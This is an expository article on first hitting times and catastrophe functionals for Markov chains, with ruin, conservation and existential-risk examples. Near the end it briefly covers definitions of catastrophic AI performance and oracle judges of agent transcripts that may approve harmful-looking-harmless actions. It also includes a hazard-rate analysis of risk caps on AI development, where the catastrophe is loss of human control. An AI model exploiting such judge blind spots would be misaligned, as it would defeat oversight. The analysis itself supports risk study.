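# Catastrophe functionals and first hitting times: the probability that a stochastic process reaches a bad set

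## What does it mean for a process to hit a bad set?

In probability theory, the first hitting time of a set of states is the first moment at which a random process enters that set. People use the idea when some states are much worse than the rest, such as when an insurer runs out of assets or a small population dies out. An analyst groups the states to avoid into a bad set, then asks how likely the process is to enter it and how soon. If the analyst can also influence the process, they can compare how different actions change that probability and timing.

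### Chains, and a small reserve

A stochastic process is a sequence of random quantities X₀, X₁, X₂ and so on, one for each period. Processes can also run in continuous time, but the ideas are easier to see in steps. The state space is the set of values that the quantities can take. The next value may depend on the entire history, but in a Markov chain it depends only on the present value.

Levin and Peres's *Markov Chains and Mixing Times* illustrates a Markov chain with a frog in a pond with two lily pads, east and west. Each morning the frog tosses the coin that lies on his pad and jumps to the other pad if it lands heads. The two coins may have different biases, so his next move depends on which pad he is on, but not on how he got there. The east coin lands heads with probability p and the west coin with probability q. A table with two rows, called a transition matrix, describes his movement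 completely. In the first row, he stays on the east pad with probability 1 − p and moves west with probability p. In the second, he moves east with probability q and stays on the west pad with probability 1 − q. The entry P(x, y) is the probability that a chain now in state x will be in state y one period later, and each row adds up to 1.

The Markov assumption is less restrictive than it seems, because the modeller chooses what the state includes. If an insurer's prospects depend on last year's claims as well as its assets, the state can include both, though this makes the state space larger.

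One example is a reserve that holds a whole number of units, with no upper limit, and starts with 2. Each period it gains one unit with probability 0.6 or loses one with probability 0.4, and if it reaches 0 it stays there. In symbols, P(i, i + 1) = 0.6 and P(i, i − 1) = 0.4 for every level i ≥ 1, and P(0, 0) = 1. *Markov Chains* (Norris, 1997) treats the general form, with any probability of a gain, as gamblers' ruin, in which a gambler stakes £1 at a time against a casino with infinite resources. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so the reserve goes through the levels 2, 3, 2, 1, 0 with probability 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.0384.

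### Actions and policies

The reserve model so far involves no decisions. A Markov decision process adds a set of actions, each with its own transition matrix. As Norris points out, these do not yet define a process, because they do not specify which action to take when. That requires a policy, π, which is a rule for choosing each action based on the states observed so far. Formally, a policy is a sequence of functions, the nth of which takes X₀, …, Xₙ and returns an action.

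A policy with a memory can spoil the Markov property. Suppose that the manager of the reserve can choose between a steady line of business and a volatile one, each with its own odds, and follows the rule "volatile until the first loss, steady ever after". At a level of 3 units, the odds for the next period then depend on whether a loss has already happened, and the level by itself does not settle them. Compare the rule "steady at 5 units or below, volatile above". Here the level fixes the action, the action fixes a row of probabilities, and the rows stacked together make one ordinary transition matrix:

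P_π(x, y) = the probability of moving from x to y under the action π(x).

Norris calls this second kind of rule a stationary policy. Once the manager chooses one, the decision process becomes a Markov chain, so comparing two such policies means comparing two chains. The first rule also fits this pattern if the modeller adds to the state a record of whether a loss has occurred.

### The set and the hitting time

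Let C, the catastrophe set, be the states that someone has designated as catastrophic. For the reserve, C contains only the level 0. The first hitting time is

τ = the smallest n ≥ 0 with Xₙ in C, and τ = ∞ if there is no such n.

The hitting probability h(x) is the probability that τ is finite when the process starts in state x.

The hitting time τ counts from 0, so a process that starts inside C has τ = 0 and h(x) = 1, as the Cambridge lecture notes *IB Markov Chains* state. Levin and Peres use a separate symbol for the first return time, which counts from 1 and records when the process comes back. That would be the wrong convention for catastrophes, since a firm that starts out bankrupt is already in the bad set at time 0.

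The hitting time τ can also be infinite, which means that the catastrophe never happens. This has probability 1 − h(x) and is usually the outcome the decision-maker hopes for. If that probability is positive, however small, the mean of τ is infinite.

Strictly, h(x) is the probability of an event about infinitely long paths. Katoen, in *Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems*, writes the event "eventually reach G" as the set of all paths with a state of G at some position. Nobody can observe such a path to its end. But the event splits into pieces that finite time settles, namely τ = 0, τ = 1, τ = 2 and so on. Each piece consists of finite paths that stay outside C until their last step and end inside it, and the product rule gives the probability of each. Adding up the pieces gives

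h(x) = P(τ = 0) + P(τ = 1) + P(τ = 2) + …, for a process that starts in x.

This works because anyone who has watched the process up to period n knows whether τ = n. They need only check that X₀, …, Xₙ₋₁ were outside C and that Xₙ is inside. A random time with this property is called a stopping time. Norris gives the last exit time, the last period that the process spends in a set, as an example of a time that is not in general a stopping time, because an observer cannot tell that a visit is the last one without knowing the future. The time one step before a hit is not in general a stopping time either, for the same reason. This case matters more for catastrophes, because it means that in general no rule for watching a process will sound an alarm exactly one period ahead of the disaster. For example, a reserve at 1 unit is in danger, but its next step is upward with probability 0.6.

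Calculations rely heavily on a theorem about stopping times, the strong Markov property. If a chain is in state y at a stopping time, what it does afterwards is independent of what it did before and has the same probabilities as for a new chain that starts in y. For example, the reserve must pass through 1 to get from 2 to 0, and when it first reaches 1, its chance of going on to reach 0 is the same as for a reserve that started at 1.

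This assumes that the observer sees the state. A manager who works from late or inaccurate accounts may run a ruined firm for months without knowing it, so she cannot follow the rule "stop when the reserve hits 0".

### Making the set absorbing

An absorbing state is one that the process never leaves once it enters. Level 0 of the reserve is absorbing by assumption. If a state in C is not absorbing, the modeller can make it so by replacing its row of the transition matrix with one that keeps the process there. The old and new chains have the same rows outside C, so they can follow the same path up to and including time τ, and τ has the same distribution in both.

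In the altered chain, a process that enters C stays there, so hitting C by period n is the same event as being in C at period n. That event depends only on the state at period n, so we can compute its probability directly from the nth power of the transition matrix, whose entries are the probabilities of moving from one state to another in n steps. The alteration also makes a policy's prescriptions inside C irrelevant.

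Making the bad set absorbing does not affect τ, but whether a catastrophe really ends the process is a substantive assumption when anything besides τ matters. If the process also earns rewards, absorption may cut off all later ones, which can change which policies look best. *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* (2026) studies a Markov decision process with linear rewards and an absorbing catastrophe boundary, where the decision-maker chooses between a safe action with a fixed payoff and a risky one that may win or lose. Under optimal play, the value of a position is convex close to the boundary and concave far from it. Because the rewards are linear, this curvature does not come from risk preferences built into them.

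### Hitting the set and spending time in it

A process that enters C for one period and then recovers completely has still hit C, because h(x) does not depend on how long the process stays there.

Norris gives two examples from resource management. A water company runs a reservoir of finite capacity and wants it to be empty for less than some acceptable fraction of the time in the long run. If supply exceeds demand on average, a large enough reservoir will always achieve this. An insurance company takes in premiums at a constant rate and pays claims at random times. It can expect a profit in the long run, but large early claims may bankrupt it first. Its probability of eventual bankruptcy is the probability that its cumulative net loss ever exceeds its initial assets.

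One of these two measures can be close to 0 while the other is 1. Suppose a reservoir has finitely many levels and can get from any level to any other. Then there are a number of periods r and a probability ε > 0 such that, from any level, the reservoir runs dry within r periods with probability at least ε. The chance that it avoids running dry for k such stretches in a row is at most (1 − ε)ᵏ, which tends to 0 as k grows. Levin and Peres use this argument to show that mean hitting times are finite in every chain of this kind. A reservoir that is empty one day in ten thousand therefore has h(x) = 1 from every level, as does one that is empty one day in ten. The two differ in how soon they run dry and how often they are empty.

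The two measures can also disagree in the opposite direction. Suppose the owner puts one unit back whenever the reserve reaches 0, so that P(0, 1) = 1. The reserve gains 0.2 units a period on average, so it eventually leaves 0 for good, and its long-run share of time at 0 is zero. There is no problem by the water company's measure, but τ has the same distribution as before, because the owner changed only what happens after the reserve reaches 0.

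The right measure depends on how the harm occurs. The hitting probability h(x) suits cases where the first entry does all the harm. The lecture slides of RWTH Aachen's *Advanced model checking* introduce the probability of reaching a set B with the remark that B could be bad states "which should be visited only seldomly". For states like these, such as network congestion, the share of time spent in B or the number of visits seems more natural to control, and h(x) gives too much weight to a single visit.

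### Catastrophe functionals, and their other names

Under a given policy and from a given starting state, the hitting time τ has a distribution, which assigns a probability to each of the values 0, 1, 2, … and ∞. A catastrophe functional gives the policy a score that depends only on this distribution. Two examples are the probability of ever hitting the bad set and the probability of hitting it within the next N periods. Two policies that give τ the same distribution therefore get the same score, even if one earns twice as much along the way or leads to a much milder disaster.

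The phrase is a convenient label, not a settled term in the literature. "Catastrophe" has a different technical meaning in the theory of birth-death processes, which model the size of a population, where it means an event that strikes the process rather than a set of states marked in advance. *On Time-Changed Birth-Death Processes with Catastrophes* (2026) calls a catastrophe effective if it occurs at a non-zero state, and studies the time of the first effective one. A modeller can reconcile the two meanings by adding a state that the process enters when the event strikes. The time of the first strike is then the hitting time of that state.

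These quantities are old, and their names vary by field. Actuaries call the hitting probability the ruin probability, and computer scientists call it the reachability probability. In biology it is the extinction probability, the name Norris uses for h when the state is the size of a population and C is the level 0. Physicists speak of first-passage probabilities, though Norris reserves "first passage time" for the version of the hitting time that starts counting at 1.

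In control theory, the reader has to check which set is the bad one. *Approximate Stochastic Reachability for High Dimensional Systems* (2019) defines a "first-hitting time safety probability" as the probability that a system under a policy π reaches a target set within N steps and stays inside a safe set until then. High values are good there, because the target is desirable and the danger lies outside the safe set. If the safe set is the whole state space and the target is the bad set C, the same formula gives the probability that τ ≤ N, and high values are bad. The mathematics of τ does not require C to be bad. In an example from Norris, a random walker pays a cost at every step until he reaches 0, so the goal is to reach 0 at low total cost.

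The reserve has only one policy to consider, and the first few ruin probabilities are easy to find by hand. The reserve starts at 2 units and changes by exactly one each period, so ruin can happen only at even periods. Ruin at period 2 requires two straight losses, which have probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Two paths lead to ruin at period 4, with a total probability of 0.0768, and five lead to it at period 6, with a total of about 0.046. The probability of ruin within six periods is therefore about 0.283, and each later even period adds a little more. Because the reserve gains on average, the sum of these infinitely many terms is less than 1, and the reserve has some chance of never running out. The exact sum is harder to see from the first few terms.

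## How is the catastrophe set chosen?

Someone has to choose which states belong in the catastrophe set C, because the definition of the hitting time τ doesn't specify them. A small change to the set can greatly change the hitting probability.

### A floor under one quantity

The simplest method is to pick one variable and set a floor for it. Insurers do this with assets, and ecologists do it with population size. In the reserve example, the floor is 0. The reserve has a 2/3 chance of ever falling one unit below its current level. It must do this twice to get from 2 to 0, so h(2) = (2/3)² = 0.444. Raising the floor to 1 increases the probability to 0.667, because one such fall is enough. Each unit added to the floor multiplies the probability by 1.5, as long as the reserve still starts at or above the floor. A reserve that starts at 10 reaches 0 with probability 0.017 and 5 with probability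 0.132.

If a set D contains every state of C, then a path that is in C is also in D. Every path therefore hits D no later than C (τ_D ≤ τ_C), and the probability of hitting D over any period is at least as high. But enlarging the set can change which of two policies is safer. Suppose that, starting from 2 units, one policy drops to 1 with probability 0.3 but always recovers, while another falls straight to 0 with probability 0.1 and otherwise loses nothing. The first policy is safer if the floor is 0, but the second is safer if the floor is 1.

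Conservation biologists choose a catastrophe set when they estimate the risk of quasi-extinction. Trouillier, Meyer and colleagues (2023), in *A comparison of population viability measures*, define this risk as the probability that a population drops below a size N at least once within a time t, so the catastrophe set is all sizes below N. They describe the choice of N and t as "a subjective decision".

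One good reason to put N above zero is that in some models the population shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it, so strict extinction cannot happen. *The critical domain size of stochastic population models* handles such a case by counting any size below 1 as extinct. Another reason is that a threshold can match a decision somebody will have to make. *Biological and Sociopolitical Sources of Uncertainty in Population Viability Analysis* gives the example of a population size that might lead an agency to relist a species as endangered.

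For the monarch butterflies of eastern North America, the estimated risk of quasi-extinction depends heavily on N. In *Quasi-extinction risk and population targets for the Eastern, migratory population*, Semmens, Semmens and colleagues (2016) measured the population by the area of Mexican forest it occupies in winter, which they put at 2.20 hectares in 2014–15. They tried thresholds from 0.01 hectares, roughly one occupied tree, to 0.25 hectares. Across this range, the estimated risk over 20 years runs from 11 to 57 per cent in the abstract and from 16 to 62 per cent in the results section, so the highest estimate is about four or five times the lowest.

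An earlier study used a threshold of 1,000 butterflies and estimated a risk of about 5 per cent over a century. Semmens and colleagues consider that threshold too optimistic. At 40 million butterflies per hectare, 1,000 would cover a quarter of a square metre, and monarchs need to cluster for warmth and find mates across half a continent. The two studies also treated noise and uncertainty differently, so the threshold explains only part of the difference between their risk estimates.

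Some conclusions hold wherever the threshold is set. According to Semmens and colleagues, a population of 6 hectares would face less than half the current risk at every threshold they tried. The estimate itself may also level off as the threshold rises. *Life‐history strategy and extinction risk in the warm desert perennial spring ephemeral*, a study of a desert plant, used a threshold of 200 plants and seeds, set "conservatively but arbitrarily", and found that higher thresholds made little difference to the estimated risk. Reporting such a check shows readers whether the arbitrary part of the choice matters.

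### Catastrophes that depend on the path

Some catastrophes depend on the path the process took to its current level. Suppose the owners of the reserve will close it after three losses in a row. A reserve at 4 units may have just gained a unit, or it may have fallen from 7 in three straight losses, so this catastrophe can't be defined as a set of levels.

As for a policy with a memory, the solution is to add a record to the state, in this case a counter k of the losses in the current run. A gain resets k to 0 and a loss raises it by 1, but once k reaches 3 it stays there. The state is now the pair (level, k), and the fall from 7 goes through (7, 0), (6, 1), (5, 2) and (4, 3). These pairs form a Markov chain, and the catastrophe set contains every pair with k = 3. Adding the counter makes the state space up to four times as large.

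*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026), a paper on keeping learning systems within safety rules, gives the general form of this device. A bad prefix is a finite beginning of a path that breaks the rule however the path continues. A rule is a safety property if every path that breaks it has a bad prefix, and a regular safety property if a finite automaton can also recognise the bad prefixes. Such an automaton has finitely many memory states, reads the path one step at a time and updates its memory in a fixed way. The loss counter is an automaton with four memory states. If we pair each state of the process with a memory state, the probability of breaking the rule equals the probability of reaching a pair whose memory state signals a bad prefix.

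This method does not cover every catastrophe. "The insurer never pays a dividend again" has no bad prefix, meaning that no finite record can establish that it has happened, because an insurer that has paid nothing for fifty years may still pay next year. It therefore has no hitting time. The same problem affects any catastrophe defined as permanent.

Path conditions can give odd results without a time limit. A reserve that never runs out goes through infinitely many periods, and with probability 1 it has three losses in a row at some point. If the business never stops, the average wait for this is only about 24 periods. Over unlimited time, every surviving reserve therefore counts as a catastrophe under this condition, while some that go bankrupt early do not. The condition makes more sense with a deadline, such as three losses in a row within the next ten periods.

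### States with no way back

A process may become certain to enter C before it does so. Suppose a manager with a reserve of 2 units signs a contract to pay 5 units in two periods. The reserve can gain at most 2 units by then, so ruin is certain once she signs. Whoever chooses C must decide whether the catastrophe dates from the signing or from the default.

Let U be the set of states from which the process reaches C with probability 1 under every policy. U includes C itself. Replacing C by U leaves the probability of ever hitting the set unchanged, for any policy and any starting state. The proof is short:

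1. A path that reaches C has also reached U, because C lies inside U.
2. Suppose that the process first enters U in some state y. Whatever the policy prescribes from then on is itself a policy for a process that starts in y. By the definition of U and the strong Markov property, the process goes on to reach C with probability 1.
3. The chance of entering U and never reaching C is therefore 0, so the two hitting probabilities are equal.

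Using U instead of C changes only the hitting time. The process hits U no later than it hits C, and strictly earlier if it passes through a doomed state before reaching C.

The earlier date is better when the score has a deadline. A manager scored on ruin within ten periods can sign a ruinous contract that falls due in the eleventh, which the score for U will catch and the score for C will miss. The earlier date is also better for an alarm, which is useless once every option has gone, because U marks the last point at which a different choice could have helped. The later date is better if the time in between has value, as it does for people who live well for decades under a distant threat. It is also safer if the model may have left out a possible action, because "every policy" covers only the policies in the model. For example, a lender the modeller forgot might still rescue the firm.

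Conservation biologists are often trying to find the boundary of U. Semmens and colleagues define their threshold as the population size at which the end of the monarch migration becomes inevitable, and they say this size is unknown. They express their uncertainty about it as a range from 0.01 to 0.25 hectares.

Certainty is a strict requirement. A reserve at 1 unit still has a 1/3 chance of never reaching 0, so in that example U contains nothing but 0. Goodall and Belardinelli work with a looser notion. They call a state safe only if the probability of reaching the unsafe set from it stays below some limit, and in one version they take the probability under the best available policy. Let D contain C together with every state from which even the best policy reaches C with probability at least r. A process that enters D then has a chance of at least r of going on to C, so

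h_C ≤ h_D ≤ h_C / r.

Adding states from which the process has at least a 50 per cent chance of reaching the original set can therefore at most double the hitting probability. In the reserve, r = 2/3 adds level 1 to the set, and the upper bound is 0.444 / 0.667 = 0.667. This is exactly the probability of reaching level 1, so the bound cannot be improved in general.

### Definitions by lost value

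A list of states covers only the disasters its author thought of. Some writers instead define a catastrophe by how much value it destroys.

The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) compares several such definitions in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. She starts with human extinction, which would be a simple set of states, but finds it too narrow because it leaves out, for example, a permanent worldwide dictatorship or a collapse after which the survivors never rebuild an advanced civilisation. She then considers any event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future, where this value is the amount that would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly.

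If "value" means the value that the future turns out to have, nobody can be sure at the time that a catastrophe has happened. A dictatorship that looks permanent may fall after ten years. This definition can also produce false positives. Helping someone across the road would count as an existential catastrophe if it led, through a long chain of accidents, to a dictatorship a century later. Greaves finds this a little strange but not clearly wrong.

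Her alternative uses expected value. Let E be the expected value of the future before an event A, E_A the expected value on the supposition that A occurs, and E_X the expected value on the supposition of immediate extinction. Then A is an existential catastrophe if

E − E_A > α(E − E_X),

where α is a large fraction. Greaves suggests that α might be 90 per cent and that 50 per cent would also be reasonable. She regards this vagueness as appropriate, because the concept is itself vague.

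Under this definition, whether an event counts as a catastrophe depends on somebody's evidence at some time. Greaves gives the example of a dictatorship that is secretly impossible to overthrow. Years after the takeover, the public discovers this and expectations collapse. The discovery was the catastrophe if E_A comes from conditioning, that is, from asking what we should expect given that the discovery has been made. Greaves prefers counterfactual imaging, in which we ask what the discovery would cause. It would not cause the regime to be permanent, so on this reading the catastrophe was the takeover.

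A hitting-time score can reward ignorance if the catastrophe set is defined by beliefs. Suppose a manager thinks it 50 per cent likely that a hidden debt has already doomed her firm, and an audit would settle the matter. If C is the set of situations in which she is at least 90 per cent sure of ruin, the audit puts her in C with probability 0.5. Cancelling the audit reduces that probability to 0 but makes the firm no safer. Greaves points out, in the case of the dictatorship, that anything that makes the bad news less likely plausibly makes good news less likely too. This gives a decision-maker who maximises expected value a reason not to avoid information, but it gives no such reason to one who minimises a hitting probability, because good news does not improve her score.

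One option is to use objective chances instead of beliefs. Greaves considers the chances that appear in ordinary large-scale descriptions of the world, under which a secret and unbreakable dictatorship is a catastrophe from the start. A Markov chain's transition probabilities are chances of this kind, since they do not depend on what anyone believes. But the world can be described at many levels, from chemistry to social science, and someone has to pick one. This is partly why Greaves leans towards evidence-based probabilities.

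Many writers refer instead to the loss of humanity's potential. If potential means the value of the best future still possible, a very small chance of recovery is enough to preserve it. Greaves describes a dictatorship with a 1 per cent chance of being overthrown. The best possible future has hardly changed, yet she thinks this should count as an existential catastrophe. The set U has the same weakness, because it excludes a state with a 1 per cent chance of escape. The looser set D, with r = 0.99, would include that state.

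Potential could also mean expected value on the assumption that humanity acts as well as possible from now on. Greaves objects that many worrying scenarios are catastrophic because nobody expects humanity to act well. If we instead judge a state by what people will actually do next, each policy would have its own set C. A reserve of 5 units, for example, might be catastrophic under a reckless manager and acceptable under a careful one. This makes policies harder to compare, since a lower hitting probability might reflect a smaller set rather than a safer policy.

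Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, propose a value-based definition for artificial intelligence. They score the design of an AI agent by its expected return V, a discounted sum of rewards averaged over everything that the designer is unsure of. They compare V with two reference values. The baseline value is the expected return if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value is the expected return of a course of events that has nothing to do with the designer's preferences and follows the distribution with the shortest computer program. In the building game Minecraft, such a distribution might fill the world with random blocks where the players' city used to be. For η between 0 and 1, performance is η-catastrophic if

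V ≤ η × (orthogonal value) + (1 − η) × (baseline value).

In their worked example, a piece moves on a 48 by 48 grid with one good and one bad location. The baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so performance is 0.5-catastrophic at 3.9 or below.

This definition measures severity by degrees and needs no list of bad states. But V is an average that the designer takes before deployment, so there is no time τ at which the catastrophe occurs. With the same reference values, an agent that always returns 3.9 has the same V as one that returns 7.8 or 0 with equal probability. An agent that returns 9 with probability 0.9 and otherwise loses everything, returning 0, has V = 8.1, so its performance is not catastrophic to any degree. Finding the chance of disaster requires the full distribution of returns.

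The reference values also introduce new assumptions. The simplest distribution depends on the programming language, and Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that one could construct a language in which the best state of the world is the simplest, though they consider such languages pathological. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), by the same three authors, had used an earlier definition that set the threshold partly by what a highly capable agent with an unrelated goal would achieve. They abandoned that definition because they came to think it relied on facts about the environment that are far from obvious.

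A third approach, also from machine learning, uses a judge, or oracle, that reads the whole transcript of what an agent observed and did and labels it catastrophic or not. The state of the process is then the entire history, which takes the idea of the loss counter to its limit. The judge labels a transcript catastrophic only if the agent made a terrible decision in response to plausible observations that it should have been able to handle. A prudent manager ruined by bad luck has therefore not caused a catastrophe in this sense, even though her reserve has hit 0.

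The restriction is needed because the approach assumes that some policy avoids catastrophe whatever the environment does. No policy could do so if the judge looked only at outcomes and the environment could produce any outcome. The resulting probability is useful for testing an agent's decisions, but it understates the chance that the disaster happens. It also depends on the judge, who may approve a harmful action that looks harmless.

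### Small sets that a policy rarely leaves

Another approach is to look for the states where a policy normally stays. *Finding Safe Zones of Markov Decision Processes Policies* (Cohen, Mansour and Moshkovitz, 2023) introduced the SafeZone problem. For a fixed policy and a horizon of H steps, the escape probability of a set F is the probability that the path leaves F at least once, which is the probability of hitting the complement of F by time H. The task is to find the smallest F whose escape probability is at most ρ, and k* denotes the size of that set.

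Building F from the states that the policy visits most minimises the expected number of states on the path that lie outside F, but it may not minimise the probability of escape, because one such state is enough for an escape. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a company that builds a light version of its office software from the most popular 90 per cent of states and leaves out the one in which users save their work. In a test on a 30 by 30 grid with room for 60 states, a greedy method of this kind chose a disconnected set that contained no complete path.

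Computing the escape probability of a given set is easy, but finding the best set is NP-hard, even when the transition matrix is known and H is only 2. No efficient method exists unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. The proof uses cliques, which are groups of points in a network that are all linked to one another. Suppose every point in a network has d links, and a walker follows a random link at each step. If the walker starts in a clique of k points, the chance of staying there for two steps is ((k − 1)/d)². Cohen and colleagues show that the chance is lower for any set of k points that is not a clique. A fast method for finding SafeZones would therefore also find cliques, which is known to be hard.

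They offer an approximation algorithm instead, which samples paths and adds each one to F with probability 1/m, where m is the number of new states the path would add. The algorithm stops when the estimated escape probability is at most 2ρ + ε. While the escape probability is still too high, the average number of states added from outside the best set is no larger than the number added from inside it, so the expected size of F is at most about 2k*. With probability at least 0.99, the smallest set from repeated runs has an escape probability of at most 2ρ + 2ε and at most (2 + δ)k* states. The user chooses the small numbers ε and δ, and smaller values require more samples. If 100 states would keep the escape probability to 5 per cent, the algorithm finds a set of little more than 200 states with an escape probability of little more than 10 per cent.

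The states outside a SafeZone are unusual, but they need not be bad. A disastrous state that the policy often visits will probably be inside the zone. The zone also depends on the policy, so it cannot serve as a common standard for comparing policies. It is useful for deciding which states to check. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a manufacturer could test every state in a robotic arm's zone. If all of those states prove harmless, C lies entirely outside the zone, and the chance of hitting C within H steps is at most the escape probability. This bound holds even if nobody has specified which states outside the zone are catastrophic.

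### Severity and nested sets

Any single set C separates catastrophes from other outcomes too sharply. A firm that owes one pound more than it has and a firm that owes a billion pounds more than it has may both be in C, while a firm with one pound left is outside.

A natural approach is to use several nested sets and report the probability of reaching each. For the reserve that starts at 10 units, an analyst might call 5 or below a warning, 3 or below a crisis, and 0 ruin. The probabilities of ever reaching these levels are 0.132, 0.059 and 0.017. Doing this for every level gives the full distribution of the lowest point the reserve ever reaches.

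Trouillier and colleagues simulated 4,574 virtual mammal species on three maps, using thresholds of 1, 5 and 10 per cent of a population's initial size. A single catastrophe set may be too few. When extinction was the only threshold, its estimated probability over 100 years was exactly 0 or 1 in 93.6 per cent of cases, so it could not distinguish among the populations at 0 or among those at 1.

Hitting probabilities for several levels do not always rank two policies. Of the two policies that start from 2 units, the first reaches 1 more often and the second reaches 0 more often, so a decision-maker has to say how much worse 0 is. If reaching 1 carries a loss of c₁ and going on to 0 adds a loss of c₂, the expected loss is c₁h₁ + c₂h₂, where h₁ and h₂ are the probabilities of hitting 1 and 0. The first policy has h₁ = 0.3 and h₂ = 0, and the second has h₁ = h₂ = 0.1, so their expected losses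 are equal when c₂ = 2c₁. If c₂ is larger than that, the first policy is better.

Nesting also requires that the disasters have an order. An oil company may want to avoid both a major spill and bankruptcy, but either can happen without the other, so it needs two separate sets. Merging them would hide which disaster a policy makes more likely.

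## Which number should a policy be scored by?

Under the same policy, the reserve that starts with 2 units has a probability of 0.283 of running out within six periods and 0.444 of ever running out. Someone comparing several policies usually wants one number for each, and which policy ranks best can depend on which number they use.

### What each score leaves out

We can draw the distribution of τ by plotting P(τ ≤ T) against T. For a process that starts outside C, the curve starts at 0 and never falls.

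The ultimate probability, P(τ < ∞), is the hitting probability h(x), the height at which the curve levels off. It ignores timing, so it can rank policies strangely. A policy that carries a one-in-a-billion risk in every period, forever, has an ultimate probability of 1, so it scores worse than a policy that destroys the firm in the first period with probability 0.999 and is perfectly safe after that.

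The finite-horizon probability, P(τ ≤ T), is the height of the curve at a chosen T. Nothing that happens after T affects it, and ruin tomorrow counts the same as ruin in period T.

The mean time, E[τ], is a score for which higher values are better. For a time that takes whole values,

E[τ] = P(τ > 0) + P(τ > 1) + P(τ > 2) + …

because a path that hits C in period 5 adds one to each of the first five terms. For the policy that destroys the firm at once with probability 0.999, the terms never fall below 0.001, so the mean time is infinite. This again beats the one-in-a-billion policy, whose mean is only a billion periods. An analyst can get a finite number by averaging over just the paths that hit C, but then the score no longer reflects how many paths do.

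The discounted score, E[γ^τ], counts a catastrophe in period n as γⁿ, where γ is between 0 and 1, and counts no catastrophe as 0. Lower values are better. The score is close to the ultimate probability of catastrophe when γ is close to 1, and depends almost entirely on the first few periods when γ is close to 0.

The hazard qₙ is the probability that the process hits C in period n, given that it has not hit C before. There is one hazard for each period, so a decision-maker who wants a single score has to take, say, the current hazard or the largest one. Either choice ignores how long the exposure lasts.

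A hazard can also fall without anyone managing the risk better. For the reserve, the hazard is 0 in the odd periods and falls from 0.16 in period 2 to 0.091 in period 4 and 0.060 in period 6. The odds of a gain or a loss never change, but the hazard falls because the reserves that survive the early periods tend to be the ones that have gained.

### Two policies that change places

Suppose policy A carries a risk of 0.10 in the first period and none afterwards, while policy B carries a risk of 0.01 in every period. The probability of catastrophe by period T ≥ 1 is 0.10 under A and 1 − 0.99ᵀ under B, so it is higher under A up to T = 10 and higher under B from T = 11.

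The discounted score of A is 0.10γ. For B we add up a geometric series:

0.01γ + 0.01 × 0.99γ² + 0.01 × 0.99²γ³ + … = 0.01γ / (1 − 0.99γ).

The two scores are equal when 1 − 0.99γ = 0.1, which gives γ = 10/11, or about 0.909. B is better below that value and A above it.

| Score | A | B | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability within 10 periods | 0.1000 | 0.0956 | B |
| Probability within 11 periods | 0.1000 | 0.1047 | A |
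| Ultimate probability | 0.10 | 1 | A |
| Mean time | infinite | 100 | A |
| Discounted score, γ = 0.9 | 0.090 | 0.083 | B |
| Discounted score, γ = 0.95 | 0.095 | 0.160 | A |
| Largest hazard | 0.10 | 0.01 | B |

People who agree on the facts can still prefer different policies if they plan over different horizons. If the owners plan to close the firm after five periods, B exposes them to a total risk of 0.049, and its later hazards don't matter. If they want the firm to last for 50 periods, B's risk is 0.395, and they seem to have little reason to prefer it.

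B's ultimate probability of 1 also assumes the manager follows B forever. Following B for five periods and then switching to something safe is a different policy, with a different curve. The ultimate probability is most informative about arrangements that are difficult to change later, and is of little use for a policy the manager will review next year.

### Hazards with a finite sum

B makes catastrophe certain because its hazards never shrink. Shrinking hazards may not be enough either, and there is an exact condition for when they are. To survive n periods, the process has to get through each of them, so

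P(τ > n) = (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) … (1 − qₙ).

If every hazard qₙ is below 1, the process has a positive chance of surviving forever exactly when the sum q₁ + q₂ + q₃ + … is finite.

Suppose first that the sum is infinite. For any q between 0 and 1, 1 − q ≤ exp(−q). Multiplying these inequalities together gives

P(τ > n) ≤ exp(−(q₁ + … + qₙ)),

and the right-hand side tends to 0 as n grows.

Now suppose that the sum is finite. Then the hazards after some period N add up to at most 1/2. A process that has survived to N hits C later with probability at most that sum, so it survives forever with probability at least 1/2. The chance of surviving to N is also positive, because it is a product of finitely many factors, each of which is positive when every hazard is below 1. Multiplying the two probabilities gives a positive chance of surviving forever. If any period had a hazard of 1, the process would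 be certain to end by then, however small the other hazards were.

Take qₙ = 1/(n + 1)², so that the hazards are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. Each factor 1 − qₙ equals n(n + 2)/(n + 1)². When we multiply them, nearly everything cancels:

P(τ > n) = (n + 2) / (2(n + 1)).

This tends to 1/2, so the process has an even chance of never hitting C.

If qₙ = 1/(n + 1), the hazards 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … also shrink to zero, but their sum is infinite. The factors are n/(n + 1), and their product is P(τ > n) = 1/(n + 1), which tends to 0, so catastrophe is certain. Half of all paths hit C in the first period, and 99 per cent have hit it by period 99. The mean time is nevertheless 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which is infinite, as it is for a process that usually survives forever.

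Whether the sum is finite depends only on the tail of the sequence. Changing the first million hazards, while keeping each below 1, would change the survival probability but not whether it is zero. A record of past hazards, however long, therefore cannot establish that long-run survival is possible without an argument for why the hazards will keep falling.

### Cumulative hazard in continuous time

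In continuous time, the hazard becomes a rate λ(t). Over a short interval of length dt, a process that has survived until t hits C with probability of about λ(t) dt. The survival probability S therefore falls at the rate λ(t)S(t), and solving this equation gives

P(τ ≤ t) = 1 − exp(−H(t)),

where H(t), the cumulative hazard, is the area under the hazard rate from 0 to t. If H stays finite as t grows, the process may survive forever. If H grows without limit, catastrophe is certain.

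*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses this formula to study limits on AI development, where the catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control. A hazard of 0.01 a month gives H = 0.12 over a year, and so a probability of about 11 per cent. A probability of 75 per cent corresponds to H = ln 4, or about 1.386. Halving that cumulative hazard would reduce the probability to 50 per cent, not 37.5, because hazards, not probabilities, add up over time.

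Gan examines a proposal by the AI Futures Project to cap each company's risk at, for example, 1 per cent a month. Such a cap limits the hazard rate but not the total risk. In Gan's scenario, development may take up to 30 months. A company that stayed at 1 per cent a month throughout would accumulate a hazard of H = 0.3, which gives a total risk of 26 per cent. Hazard rates from separate sources add, so three such companies would together produce a risk of 59 per cent.

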